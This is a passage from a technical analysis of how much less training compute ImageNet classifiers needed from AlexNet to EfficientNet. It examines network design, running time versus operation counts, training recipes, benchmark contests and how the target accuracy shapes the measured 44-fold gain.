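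The pointwise step accounts for about 95% of MobileNet's operations. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reduced this computation by dividing the channels into groups and applying each filter only to the channels in its own group. AlexNet had already used groups to split its work between two graphics processors. Grouping alone keeps information within each group from one layer to the next, so ShuffleNet also rearranges the channels between layers. With eight groups, this shuffle cut the top-1 error from 37.6% to 32.4%.

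Zhang and colleagues also give cost formulas for comparing their block with that of ResNet. For c channels, narrowed to m inside the block, and g groups, the multiply-adds at each position of the grid are:

- ResNet block: 2cm + 9m²
- ShuffleNet block: 2cm/g + 9m

A ResNet block with 240 channels, narrowed to 60 inside the block, needs 61,200 multiply-adds per position in the feature map. A ShuffleNet block with the same widths and three groups needs 10,140, about six times fewer. Zhang and colleagues used the saving to add channels, which they consider critical for very small networks.

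### Architecture search

Tan and Le designed EfficientNet-b0 with an automated search. A program generated candidate networks and scored each one by its accuracy and its number of operations:

score = accuracy × (operations ÷ 400 million)^(−0.07)

The search multiplied a candidate's accuracy by about 0.95 if it used twice the target of 400 million operations. Such a candidate would need almost 81% accuracy to match a network with 77% at the target size. The search rewarded low operation counts rather than short running times because Tan and Le were not designing for a particular chip. Hernandez and Brown's measure depends on both operations per image and the number of training epochs, but the search did not reward learning in fewer epochs.

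Hernandez and Brown associate architecture search with the 1.8-fold gain of EfficientNet-b0 over ShuffleNet v2. Part of this gain may come from the special training recipe and from squeeze-and-excitation, a component that Tan and Le added to the building blocks by hand. Squeeze-and-excitation strengthens or weakens each channel depending on the image. When Zhang and colleagues added it to a larger version of ShuffleNet, the error fell from 26.3% to 24.7% with less than 1% more operations. Hernandez and Brown do not list this component among their five changes.

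### The size of the network

ResNet-50 was built for a much higher accuracy than AlexNet's, so it is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown shrank it using Tan and Le's rule for resizing networks to find out how much compute the extra size uses. The rule changes depth (number of layers), width (number of channels) and image resolution together. Operations grow in proportion to the depth and to the squares of the width and the resolution. Tan and Le found that a network with about twice the operations should be 1.2 times deeper and 1.1 times wider, with a resolution 1.15 times higher.

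Hernandez and Brown applied the rule twice in reverse, dividing ResNet-50's depth by about 1.4, its width by 1.2 and its resolution by 1.3. The smaller network reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute than the full-size ResNet-50. It used about 3.4 times fewer operations per image, so it must have needed around 13 epochs instead of 8. Its total compute would be about 56 petaFLOP, slightly less than GoogLeNet's 61.

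This gain comes from fitting the network to an easy target, and the smaller network would be a worse choice for reaching ResNet-50's final accuracy. The test also explains ResNet-50's poor result better than it explains the 44-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown report that AlexNet was already the optimal size for its own accuracy, and their tests of larger and smaller versions of ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 suggest that those networks are close to the right size too. Correcting for oversized networks therefore can't account for much of the 44-fold difference.

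The resizing rule could still be a better way to build networks of any size. It did not set the size of EfficientNet-b0, which came from the search and is the starting point for the scaling. When Tan and Le enlarged EfficientNet-b0 to about 1.8 billion operations, increasing the depth, width or resolution alone gave a top-1 accuracy of about 79%, and increasing all three together gave 81.1%.

### Why the separate gains do not multiply

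Multiplying the gains from batch normalisation (14-fold), GoogLeNet (4.3-fold), resizing (2.1-fold) and EfficientNet (1.8-fold) gives about 230, five times the measured total, even without counting residual connections. These factors come from different networks and target accuracies, and they overlap. For example, two changes that both speed up early learning cannot both save the same epochs. Hernandez and Brown warn that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

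They roughly divide the savings by crediting sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain, which leaves at most a factor of 5.8 out of ShuffleNet v2's 25 for batch normalisation and residual connections together. This assumes that GoogLeNet's whole gain came from sparsity and that the different kind of sparsity in ShuffleNet was worth at least as much. Neither assumption has been tested directly, so the 5.8 is little more than a guess.

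### From phones to large networks

Four of the five networks that held the record after AlexNet were designed for small devices or at a similar size. Howard and colleagues built MobileNet for phones and other embedded devices. Zhang and colleagues designed ShuffleNet for phones, drones and robots, to run on 10 to 150 million operations per image. Tan and Le describe EfficientNet-b0 as a "mobile-size baseline". The designers wanted networks that need little compute to run, and low training compute was a by-product.

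Some of the changes help small networks most. Zhang and colleagues compared ShuffleNets with and without grouped pointwise convolutions at three sizes, with equal operations within each size. The best grouping lowered the top-1 error by 1.2 points at 140 million operations, 3.5 points at 38 million and 4.4 points at 13 million. They suggest that grouping helps because it allows more channels for the same number of operations, and small networks have too few channels. Ma and colleagues removed grouping from the pointwise convolutions in ShuffleNet v2, partly because it slowed the network on real hardware.

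Other changes also worked in large networks. He and colleagues used residual connections and batch normalisation in networks of up to 152 layers, the deepest of which needs 11.3 billion operations per image. Tan and Le enlarged EfficientNet-B0 into a family of networks that all use depthwise convolutions. The largest, EfficientNet-B7, needs 37 billion operations per image, about 95 times as many as B0, and reaches 84.3% top-1 accuracy. Vision Transformers, newer networks that compare patches of an image with each other instead of sliding filters across it, also use residual connections but normalise without using the batch.

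Depthwise convolutions still work in a network as large as EfficientNet-B7, but Tan and Le do not report how much training compute they save there. The paper compares networks by parameters, operations per image and inference speed. Its results therefore bear mainly on the 2-fold reduction in operations per image, the smaller of the two factors in the 44-fold gain, and provide little evidence on whether the 22-fold reduction in epochs would hold for larger networks.

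## What changes when running time is measured and old networks are retrained

The 44-fold figure counts operations, not the hours or money spent on training. Some critics say it overstates progress because a network with fewer operations does not necessarily train faster. Ma and colleagues, whose ShuffleNet v2 held the record for least compute in 2018, similarly call the operation count an "indirect" metric and recommend measuring speed on the chip that will run the network.

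### Why fewer operations can take as long

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before multiplying them, and then write the results back. Graphics processors and TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) multiply much faster than they fetch, so they come close to full speed only when they use each fetched number in many multiplications.

A standard convolution uses each input value many times. In the layer that served as the example for separable convolutions, with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, all 256 filters use each input value at nine positions, so each value takes part in 2,304 multiply-adds. In the depthwise step only one filter uses it, so the number falls to 9. The depthwise step makes up only about 3% of the separable layer's multiply-adds, but it reads about 50,000 values and writes about 50,000, as many as the pointwise step. Replacing the standard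 layer with a separable one therefore cuts the arithmetic 8.7-fold but roughly doubles the memory traffic for the image data.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, timed a range of networks on the same Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The next table combines their speeds with the epochs that Hernandez and Brown measured. The last two columns compare each network with EfficientNet-b0.

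| Network | Billion operations per image | Images per second | Epochs to AlexNet's accuracy | Relative operations to target | Relative time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 7,961 | 15 | 16 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 3.7 | 4,863 | 9 | 20 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 2,537 | 8 | 20 | 2.9 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.4 | 3,702 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

ResNet-18 uses more than four times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-b0 but processes images twice as fast. EfficientNet-b0 still reaches AlexNet's accuracy sooner because it needs fewer epochs, but its advantage over ResNet-18 is only 1.7-fold in time, compared with 16-fold in operations. The time column is approximate because the speeds appear to be for classifying images with a trained network, and training adds a backward pass.

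Wightman and his colleagues did not time AlexNet, so the same calculation can't be done directly for the 44-fold figure. On their V100, ResNet-50 performed about 10 trillion multiply-adds per second and EfficientNet-b0 about 1.4 trillion. If AlexNet, which has no depthwise convolutions, ran at ResNet-50's rate, the 44-fold reduction in operations would mean about a 6-fold reduction in time on this chip. This is only an illustration, because the result depends on the assumed rate.

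The same gap appears in training times. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared EfficientNet-B6 with an enlarged 350-layer ResNet that also reaches 84.0% top-1 accuracy. The ResNet uses 69 billion operations per image and EfficientNet-B6 uses 38 billion. (Bello and colleagues seem to count a multiply-add as two operations, because their figure for EfficientNet-B7 is twice Tan and Le's.) Yet a training step on TPUs took 1.1 seconds for the ResNet and 3.0 seconds for EfficientNet-B6, so the ResNet performed about five times as many operations per second. On V100s, the ResNet was 3.3 times faster. It also needed less than half the memory, despite having almost four times as many parameters. Bello and colleagues attribute the difference to EfficientNet's depthwise convolutions, which work on large grids of values and do little arithmetic for each value they read.

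Networks without depthwise convolutions also run below the hardware's top speed. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) measured ResNet-50 at 7.6 trillion FLOP per second on a V100 that can perform 15.7 trillion at the same precision. Much of the lost time went to batch normalisation and to the function that sets negative values to zero. Removing both raised the speed by about 20%. Batch normalisation, which Hernandez and Brown credit with part of the 44-fold gain, thus takes more time than its small number of operations suggests.

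Hernandez and Brown counted operations because they wanted to measure "exclusively algorithmic improvement", and running time would also include the effects of faster chips and better software. They report that arithmetic, rather than memory or communication between chips, usually limited their own experiments.

Separating algorithms from hardware is a good reason to count operations. The remark about their own experiments is less convincing for this series, because the last four record-holders all use depthwise convolutions, the operations that current chips handle worst. Counting operations also favours designs, such as EfficientNet-b0, that reduce arithmetic even where it takes little time. The 44-fold figure is therefore a fair measure of how much less arithmetic the task needs, but it probably overstates how much sooner a training run finishes on the hardware of its period.

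### New recipes for old networks

Some of the apparent progress in network design may be progress in training. A new network usually comes with a new training recipe, but its designers often compare it with an older network's published accuracy, which was achieved with an older recipe.

Wightman and colleagues tested how much a better training recipe can contribute on its own, keeping the ResNet-50 of 2015 essentially unchanged. Published top-1 accuracies for this network already ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, depending on the paper. Their recipes use a different optimiser and a different measure of error, and distort the training images more strongly, for instance by blending two photographs or pasting part of one into another. There are three versions, A1 to A3, for different amounts of compute. The compute column in the next table is calculated from the number of epochs and the square of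 the image width.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | Image width in training (pixels) | Relative training compute | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch recipe | 90 | 224 | 1 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

When Wightman and colleagues repeated the A2 recipe with 100 different random starting points, accuracy stayed between 79.5% and 80.0%, so luck does not explain these gains.

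A3 is the most relevant version for algorithmic efficiency. It is two points more accurate than the standard recipe and uses 43% less compute, which is a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.8 without any change to the network. A1 and A2 gain more accuracy but use several times more compute, so comparing them with the 90-epoch recipe mixes the effect of better methods with that of longer training.

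Bello and colleagues separated these two effects more clearly. They started from a 200-layer ResNet with 79.0% top-1 accuracy after 90 epochs and added one change at a time. Extending training to 350 epochs lowered accuracy by half a point because the network overfitted. The longer training helped only after they added techniques that limit overfitting. One of these, label smoothing, trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label, and it raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Reducing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, gave the largest single gain, 1.5 points, because the decay had become too strong in combination with the new techniques.

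Together, the training changes raised the network's accuracy to 82.2%. Two small design changes then raised it to 83.4%, so training methods account for about three quarters of the total improvement. The measured contribution of each change depends on the order in which Bello and colleagues added them. Dropout, for instance, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points because they added it before reducing the weight decay.

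At least in this experiment, the old recipe could not have reached the new accuracy by running longer. A comparison at 82.2% would therefore give no finite compute-equivalent gain for the training methods, as with the invented method A, which never reaches the higher target.

EfficientNet-B0 gained nothing from the recipes for ResNet-50. It reached 77.0% with A1, compared with 77.1% in its original form, probably because Tan and Le had already trained it with a modern recipe. Retraining does narrow the gap between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4, which both use a little over 4 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-B4 leads by 6.8 points (82.9% to 76.1%) with the original recipes and by 2.5 points with the best recipe for each, so more than half of the original gap came from training. ResNet-50 also processes images 4.5 times faster than EfficientNet-B4 on a V100.

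This doesn't mean that the design of a network hardly matters. EfficientNet-B4 keeps a real lead at an equal operation count, and Wightman and colleagues tuned their recipes for ResNet-50 and applied them to the other networks without adjustment. They warn that the best recipe for one network need not be the best for another, which makes even a comparison under a single recipe potentially unfair. To demonstrate this, they tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of about the same size:

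| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Whether ResNet-50 or DeiT-S is more accurate depends on the training recipe, since each wins under its own. On a separate set of test images, DeiT-S was ahead under both recipes, but by only 0.2 points under ResNet-50's.

Hernandez and Brown partly avoided the problem by using nearly the same settings for every network except AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0. The retrained ResNets make it more plausible that a better training recipe would also have helped the older networks, including AlexNet. If AlexNet could be trained with less compute, the 44-fold gain would be smaller.

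But the new recipes can't simply be used to correct the 44-fold figure. Both teams worked with ResNets and later designs and aimed for the highest final accuracy, whereas the figure depends on how quickly a network reaches AlexNet's much lower accuracy. Wightman and colleagues found that stochastic depth and repeated augmentation (several distorted copies of the same image in one batch) improve the final result but slow down early training, and they left both out of the short A3 recipe. A recipe that adds four points after 600 epochs could therefore make a network slower to match AlexNet.

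Bello and colleagues also caution that improvements in training methods may transfer less well than improvements in network design. For example, data augmentation, which distorts training images, helps more on small datasets. Both kinds of improvement count as algorithmic progress on ImageNet, but the gain from a training method that mainly prevents overfitting on 1.28 million images may not carry over to much larger datasets.

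### Contests for the fastest and cheapest run

DAWNBench, a contest run by Stanford researchers from November 2017 to April 2018, measured how long it took to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which is about ResNet-50's level. Entrants could use any network and any hardware, and the contest also recorded the cost of renting the machines. By the deadline, entrants including Google, Intel and the research group fast.ai had brought the time below 30 minutes, and later entries needed less than 3 minutes.

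Hernandez and Brown report that the cost of such a run fell from the contest's original $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. They date the $12.60 to September 2017, which can't be right because the contest had not yet started. They probably meant September 2018, since they also write that the drop took less than a year from the announcement.

The 184-fold fall in cost is much larger than the 44-fold gain and happened much faster, but it combines several effects. Hernandez and Brown list better algorithms, faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip. They estimate that the operations needed for roughly the same accuracy fell 10-fold over about four years, from ResNet to EfficientNet, so algorithms that save operations probably account for only a small part of the fall in cost. Some entrants saved operations, for example by starting training on small images and enlarging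 them later, but the dollar figure does not show how much this contributed.

The fastest training run can use more operations than a slower one. Coleman and colleagues show this with two ResNet entries to MLPerf, a contest that followed DAWNBench in 2018 and prescribed the network and the optimiser. One entry used a single server with eight graphics processors, and the other used 80 such servers. The larger system processed images 28 times faster, but it had to train with larger batches, which raised the number of epochs from 63 to 82 and the number of operations by about 30%. It reached the target 21.6 times sooner with 80 times the hardware. Almost two thirds of its time went to communication between processors.

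A fast training result may not be repeatable. When Coleman and colleagues reran several DAWNBench entries five times each, one reached the 93% accuracy target in only three runs. The fast entries did, however, classify newly collected photographs nearly as well as ordinary ResNets, so the entrants had not gained speed by training networks that work only on the contest's test images.

### What better training algorithms add on fixed networks

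Unlike DAWNBench, which let entrants change everything at once, AlgoPerf isolates the training algorithm. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* because they believed that progress on training algorithms had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare them. AlgoPerf fixes the network, dataset, target accuracy and hardware (eight V100s). Entrants may change only how the weights are updated after each batch, including the learning-rate schedule, and how the batches are chosen. The score depends on running time, so an algorithm that needs fewer steps but more work per step gets credit only if it finishes sooner.

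*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition. Two of the competition's eight tasks use ImageNet. Entrants had to train ResNet-50 to 77.4% top-1 accuracy within 17.5 hours and a Vision Transformer to 77.3% within 21.5 hours. In the main category, the organisers tried five settings for each algorithm and kept the fastest run that reached the target. They repeated this five times and took the median, so an algorithm had to succeed in at least three repetitions. The next table gives the share of the time budget that four of the eleven algorithms used.

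| Training algorithm | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NadamW (the baseline) | target not reached reliably | 0.91 |
| Generalized Adam | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Schedule Free AdamW | target not reached | 0.57 |
| Distributed Shampoo | target not reached reliably | 0.43 |

Training the Vision Transformer took about 9 hours with Distributed Shampoo and about 20 with the baseline, a 2.1-fold gain from the training algorithm alone. The baseline adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Distributed Shampoo also accounts for how the weights in a layer interact. Entrants wrote their programs in one of two software frameworks, which could affect the times, but after much tuning the organisers got the frameworks' speeds mostly within 12% of each other.

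On ResNet-50, only Generalized Adam reached the target reliably, and it used almost the whole budget. The baseline and two other algorithms reached it in some repetitions and narrowly missed it in the rest. A second category allowed three times as much running time but no per-task tuning, and none of its six algorithms reached the target. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the settings used to define the target may have suited this well-studied network unusually well. Because the baseline did not reach the target reliably, the results give no reliable estimate of speed-up over it on ResNet-50.

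Across all eight tasks, Distributed Shampoo was about 28% faster than the baseline, counting any missed target as reached just after time ran out. This gain is much smaller than the 44-fold one, but it is measured against a strong modern baseline and excludes all improvements in network design.

These later results do not extend the 44-fold series past 2019. AlgoPerf measures training time in hours, and its ImageNet targets are almost 20 points above AlexNet's top-1 accuracy. The A3 recipe for ResNet-50 can be compared in operations, but it would not set a record. It uses about 210 billion operations per training image over all epochs, excluding the backward pass. By the same count, EfficientNet-b1 reaches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 with about 50 billion, in 71 epochs. A3 ends about two points above that accuracy, so the comparison is not exact, but a 2015 network with a 2021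 recipe still seems to need several times more operations than the best network of 2019. ResNet-50 may well take less time to train, though, because it makes much better use of the chips.

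## How the target accuracy sets the compute budget and the measured gain

A compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the compute that an old and a new network need to reach the same target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy, 79.1% top-5, as the target, and a network from 2019 passes it within a few epochs. At a higher target, both networks need more compute, and the gain can be very different.

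### Two invented learning curves

Let C be training compute in some convenient unit, and suppose that the accuracy of two methods rises with compute as follows:

old method: accuracy = 80% × C ÷ (C + 10)

new method: accuracy = 90% × C ÷ (C + 5)

With more and more compute, the old method approaches 80% without reaching it, and the new method approaches 90%. Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed for a target of T percent:

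old method: C = 10 × T ÷ (80 − T)

new method: C = 5 × T ÷ (90 − T)

The gain is the first amount divided by the second, or 2 × (90 − T) ÷ (80 − T). The last column of the table gives the halving time, assuming the new method appeared four years after the old one.

| Target accuracy | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 36 months |
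| 60% | 30 | 10 | 3 | 30 months |
| 70% | 70 | 17.5 | 4 | 24 months |
| 75% | 150 | 25 | 6 | 19 months |
| 79% | 790 | 36 | 22 | 11 months |
| 79.9% | 7,990 | 40 | 202 | 6 months |
| 85% | never reaches it | 85 | infinite | none |

The gain rises only from 2.5-fold to 4-fold as the target accuracy goes from 40% to 70%, then grows without limit as the target approaches 80%. Raising the target from 79% to 79.9% takes ten times as much compute with the old method but only about 10% more with the new one. The old method can't reach targets above 80%, so the gain can't be calculated there. Every row compares the same two methods, so two researchers could correctly report gains of 3-fold and 200-fold if they chose different targets.

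*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C ÷ f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. In the example, f(30) is 3 and f(790) is 22, so the gain is scale-dependent. A scale-invariant gain would be the same at every C. Choosing a target accuracy sets the value of C. The 44-fold gain is f at AlexNet's 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and f could be larger or smaller at other values of C.

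AlexNet's accuracy is a low target for EfficientNet-b0, but AlexNet itself reached it only at the end of training, when it was improving slowly. This is a milder case of the steep rise in compute near the bottom of the table. A target of 70% would probably have given less than a 44-fold gain, because AlexNet would have reached it while still improving quickly.

The accuracy ceiling also depends on what counts as the old method, because a researcher can build a larger network of the same kind. VGG-11 is roughly an enlarged AlexNet. It needs 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach 79.1%, but it levels off at 86.8% in Hernandez and Brown's copy. AlexNet as built never reaches a target above 79.1%, so the gain at any such target is infinite. If the old method includes ever larger AlexNets, the compute needed to reach a higher target would be finite and might rise steeply. Hernandez and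 Brown compared individual networks, so they did not measure that compute.

### The gain at ResNet-50's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate of progress might depend heavily on the target accuracy, so they made what they call a "shallow investigation" of a second target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of PyTorch's ResNet-50. Tan supplied the matching figure for EfficientNet-b1, the next larger network after EfficientNet-b0, which reached 92.9% after 71 epochs with the same shortened warm-up.

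Hernandez and Brown report a 10-fold reduction in compute over four years, with a halving time of 17 months. *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's announcement of the results, calls this similar to the 16-month halving time at AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown were surprised by how close the two figures were, but they add that the rate may still depend on the level of performance.

The published figures are inconsistent. A 10-fold reduction is 3.3 halvings, which over four years gives a halving time of 14 months. The same paper also reports a 10-fold reduction in the compute needed to classify an image with a trained network (inference). This gain is also from ResNet-50 to an EfficientNet, but the paper gives a period of three and a half years and a halving time of 13 months.

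OpenAI's tracker adds another version of the gain. It lists ResNet-50 at 17 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-b1 at 0.75, next to a reduction factor of 10, but 17 ÷ 0.75 is 23. The two entries seem to follow different rules:

- Ninety epochs of ResNet-50, at 4.1 billion operations per image and with the factor of 3 that includes the backward pass, come to about 17 teraflop/s-days.
- For EfficientNet-b1, 0.75 teraflop/s-days over 71 epochs is 0.71 billion operations per image, which matches its forward pass alone.

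With the backward pass included, EfficientNet-b1's total would be 2.25 teraflop/s-days and the gain about 8-fold. Halving the compute every 17 months for four years gives a 7-fold gain, so Hernandez and Brown may have calculated the 17 months from a total that included the backward pass.

The period is uncertain too. The tracker dates ResNet-50 to 10 January 2015, while Epoch AI's data on training compute date the ResNets to 10 December 2015. The January date is almost certainly a mistake, because the tracker also gives January dates for three language papers that Epoch AI places on the same day of a later month in the same year. EfficientNet was published in May 2019, about 42 months after December 2015. The table shows the halving time for each combination of gain and period.

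| Gain | 53 months (tracker's date) | 48 months (paper's "4 years") | 42 months (December 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (backward pass counted for both) | 18 months | 16 months | 14 months |
| 10 (as published) | 16 months | 14 months | 13 months |
| 23 (tracker's figures as listed) | 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |

The best-supported figures are an 8-fold gain over 42 months, or a halving time of 14 months. That is close to the 15-month halving time between the first and last records at AlexNet's accuracy, so the agreement that surprised Hernandez and Brown still holds after the corrections.

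But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both comparisons set the target at the old network's final accuracy. The old network changes along with the target, since AlexNet never reaches 92.9%. The agreement suggests that the field progressed at similar rates starting from 2012 and from 2015, but it does not show how the gain between two fixed methods changes when the target rises, which the invented curves illustrate.

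Hernandez and Brown's data allow a rough test of whether the gain depends on training scale, using ResNets and EfficientNets. At AlexNet's accuracy, EfficientNet-b0 needs 20 times less compute than ResNet-50 and about 9 times less than the shrunken ResNet, which suits this target better. At ResNet-50's accuracy, the gain from ResNet to EfficientNet is about 8-fold. The gain between the two designs therefore hardly changed while the EfficientNets' compute grew 32-fold, from 6 to about 190 petaFLOP. The test covers only two targets, and the two designs used different training recipes.

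The saving comes from a different source at ResNet-50's accuracy than at AlexNet's. EfficientNet-b1 needs 71 epochs to ResNet-50's 90, a factor of only 1.3, and nearly all the rest of the saving comes from using about 6 times fewer operations per image. The 22-fold saving in epochs over AlexNet therefore seems to depend on a target that modern networks reach early in training.

### Predicted halving times at harder targets

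Erdil and Besiroglu object to measuring progress at a single target. If the target is easy, a larger budget soon brings early networks up to it, and better algorithms seem to matter little. If it is hard, early networks may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, and better algorithms seem to explain almost everything. In an appendix they list the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy:

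| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

These figures are predictions from the paper's statistical model, not measurements from training networks of successive years to 84%. The appendix lists them as estimates without describing the calculation, but applying the model's published coefficients to the year 2017 and 1.28 million training images reproduces the first four to within 0.1 months.

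The halving time of 0.67 months, or about 20 days, in the 88% row is not a believable rate of progress. It results from a ceiling on accuracy in the model. Compute and the number of training images both limit accuracy in the model, so with a fixed number of images, no amount of compute can push accuracy past the ceiling. For 1.28 million images, the coefficients put the ceiling at about 86% for methods from 2012 and 88% for methods from 2022, because better algorithms raise it slightly each year. When the ceiling passes a given target, the predicted compute for that target falls from infinite to finite and keeps falling very fast for a while, as in the 79.9% row of the invented example.

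Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) warn in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of their paper, that the choice of target accuracy can change the estimated pace about tenfold. That range depends on the 88% row. As the target rises from 60% to 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third.

Results in the same appendix weaken one of their explanations for why their estimated halving time, nine months, is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target and that low targets make progress look slower. But their model predicts a halving time of 7.7 months at 60%, which is close to AlexNet's accuracy, and that is less than half of 16. Raising the target to 80% shortens it by only one month. The nine-month figure is longer than any in the table partly because it leaves out gains in the use of data. Most of the gap between 9 and 16 must therefore have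 other causes, such as the choice of networks or the way each study fitted its trend. Some of the gap may also be noise, since the nine-month estimate has a wide confidence interval that includes 16.

### How small the training runs were

Because the target accuracy was low, the runs behind the 44-fold figure were small. Hernandez and Brown's totals are 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ for EfficientNet-b0, after doubling them to count each multiply-add as two operations, as most other published estimates do. If EfficientNet-b0 trained at the same rate as it classifies images, a single V100 could train it to AlexNet's accuracy in a little over an hour.

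In July 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, xAI's language model that also processes images, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about a billion times AlexNet's compute and 40 billion times EfficientNet-b0's.

Recent vision models take far more training compute than the runs in the AlexNet series, though less than the largest AI models. Epoch AI's table lists Google's ViT-22B, a Vision Transformer from 2023, at 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 16 million times the compute of EfficientNet-b0's run. It lists Meta's video generator Movie Gen (2024) at 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. None were image models, though it suspected that three video generators had also reached that level.

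Some of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI has published two figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that differ more than threefold, 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Errors of that size matter little next to ratios in the millions.

A run that is small by today's standards may have been large for its time. The next table compares each of five record-holders with the largest vision or language run that Epoch AI lists for the same year. The record-holders' compute is doubled for consistency.

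| Year | Record-holder | FLOP to AlexNet's accuracy | Largest listed run of the year (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ (vision) | 1.1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ (language) | 2,400 |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet v1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁰ (vision) | 33,000 |
| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 8.7 × 10²¹ (vision) | 400,000 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10²² (language) | 2.8 million |

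AlexNet's training run was close to the largest of 2012, but EfficientNet-b0's used almost three million times less compute than the largest run of 2019. The gap opened because better methods cut the compute needed to reach the fixed target 44-fold, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about 55,000-fold. So after 2012, the series never measured algorithms at anything like the scale of the leading models of the time.

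The third comparison is with the most compute that still improves accuracy when training on the 1.28 million contest images. Networks trained on these images for the highest possible accuracy use far more compute than the runs in the AlexNet series. Epoch AI lists the 152-layer ResNet at 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 800 times EfficientNet-b0's run and about 20 times AlexNet's. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 600 epochs with their A1 recipe, using about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the network was slightly more accurate than after 300 epochs.

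Beyond this level, extra compute brings less and less. For a method from 2019 trained on 1.28 million images, Erdil and Besiroglu's coefficients predict the following top-1 accuracies:

- 77% with AlexNet's compute
- 80% with 20 times as much
- 83% with 1,000 times as much
- 86% with a million times as much

The last two are extrapolations, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the model may fail far from the data behind it.

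The AlexNet series stops far below the compute its dataset could support, so a researcher could repeat the comparison on ImageNet with perhaps a thousand times more compute than EfficientNet-b0 used. Such a run would still be several orders of magnitude smaller than the largest vision runs, and closing that gap requires more images. The tracker's rules allow no training images from outside ImageNet, so even a continued series would have remained confined to small runs.

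### Multiplying by the growth in compute

Hernandez and Brown nevertheless applied the measured 25-fold gain to the largest runs, multiplying it by a 300,000-fold growth in compute to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. The 300,000 comes from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's *AI and compute* (2018), the OpenAI analysis that also estimated AlexNet's training compute at 470 petaFLOP. They found that the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The run at the top of the trend was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates correct within a factor of 2 or 3 for each system.

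The factor of 25 is ShuffleNet v2's gain, because EfficientNet appeared only in 2019.

Hernandez and Brown describe the product as "somewhat defensible" under a particular definition of effective compute. They imagine scaling up the methods of 2012 until they match the systems of 2018, using more compute, more parameters, more data to prevent overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The growth in effective compute is then the compute that the scaled-up methods would need divided by the compute that AlexNet used.

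They first considered a different definition, based on what an elite team in 2012 could have achieved with a huge budget, which nobody can observe. They suggest that one could approximate it by giving the problems to physicists and mathematicians who do not know modern machine learning, but this would be very expensive.

A run 300,000 times larger than AlexNet's uses about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the gain, as Hernandez and Brown define it, is still 25-fold at that scale, the methods of 2012 would need about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the result. But they measured the 25-fold gain against an old-method run of 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is about 13 million times less (or about 7 million after correcting for the way they counted). The estimate therefore assumes that the gain stays the same across almost seven orders of magnitude of compute.

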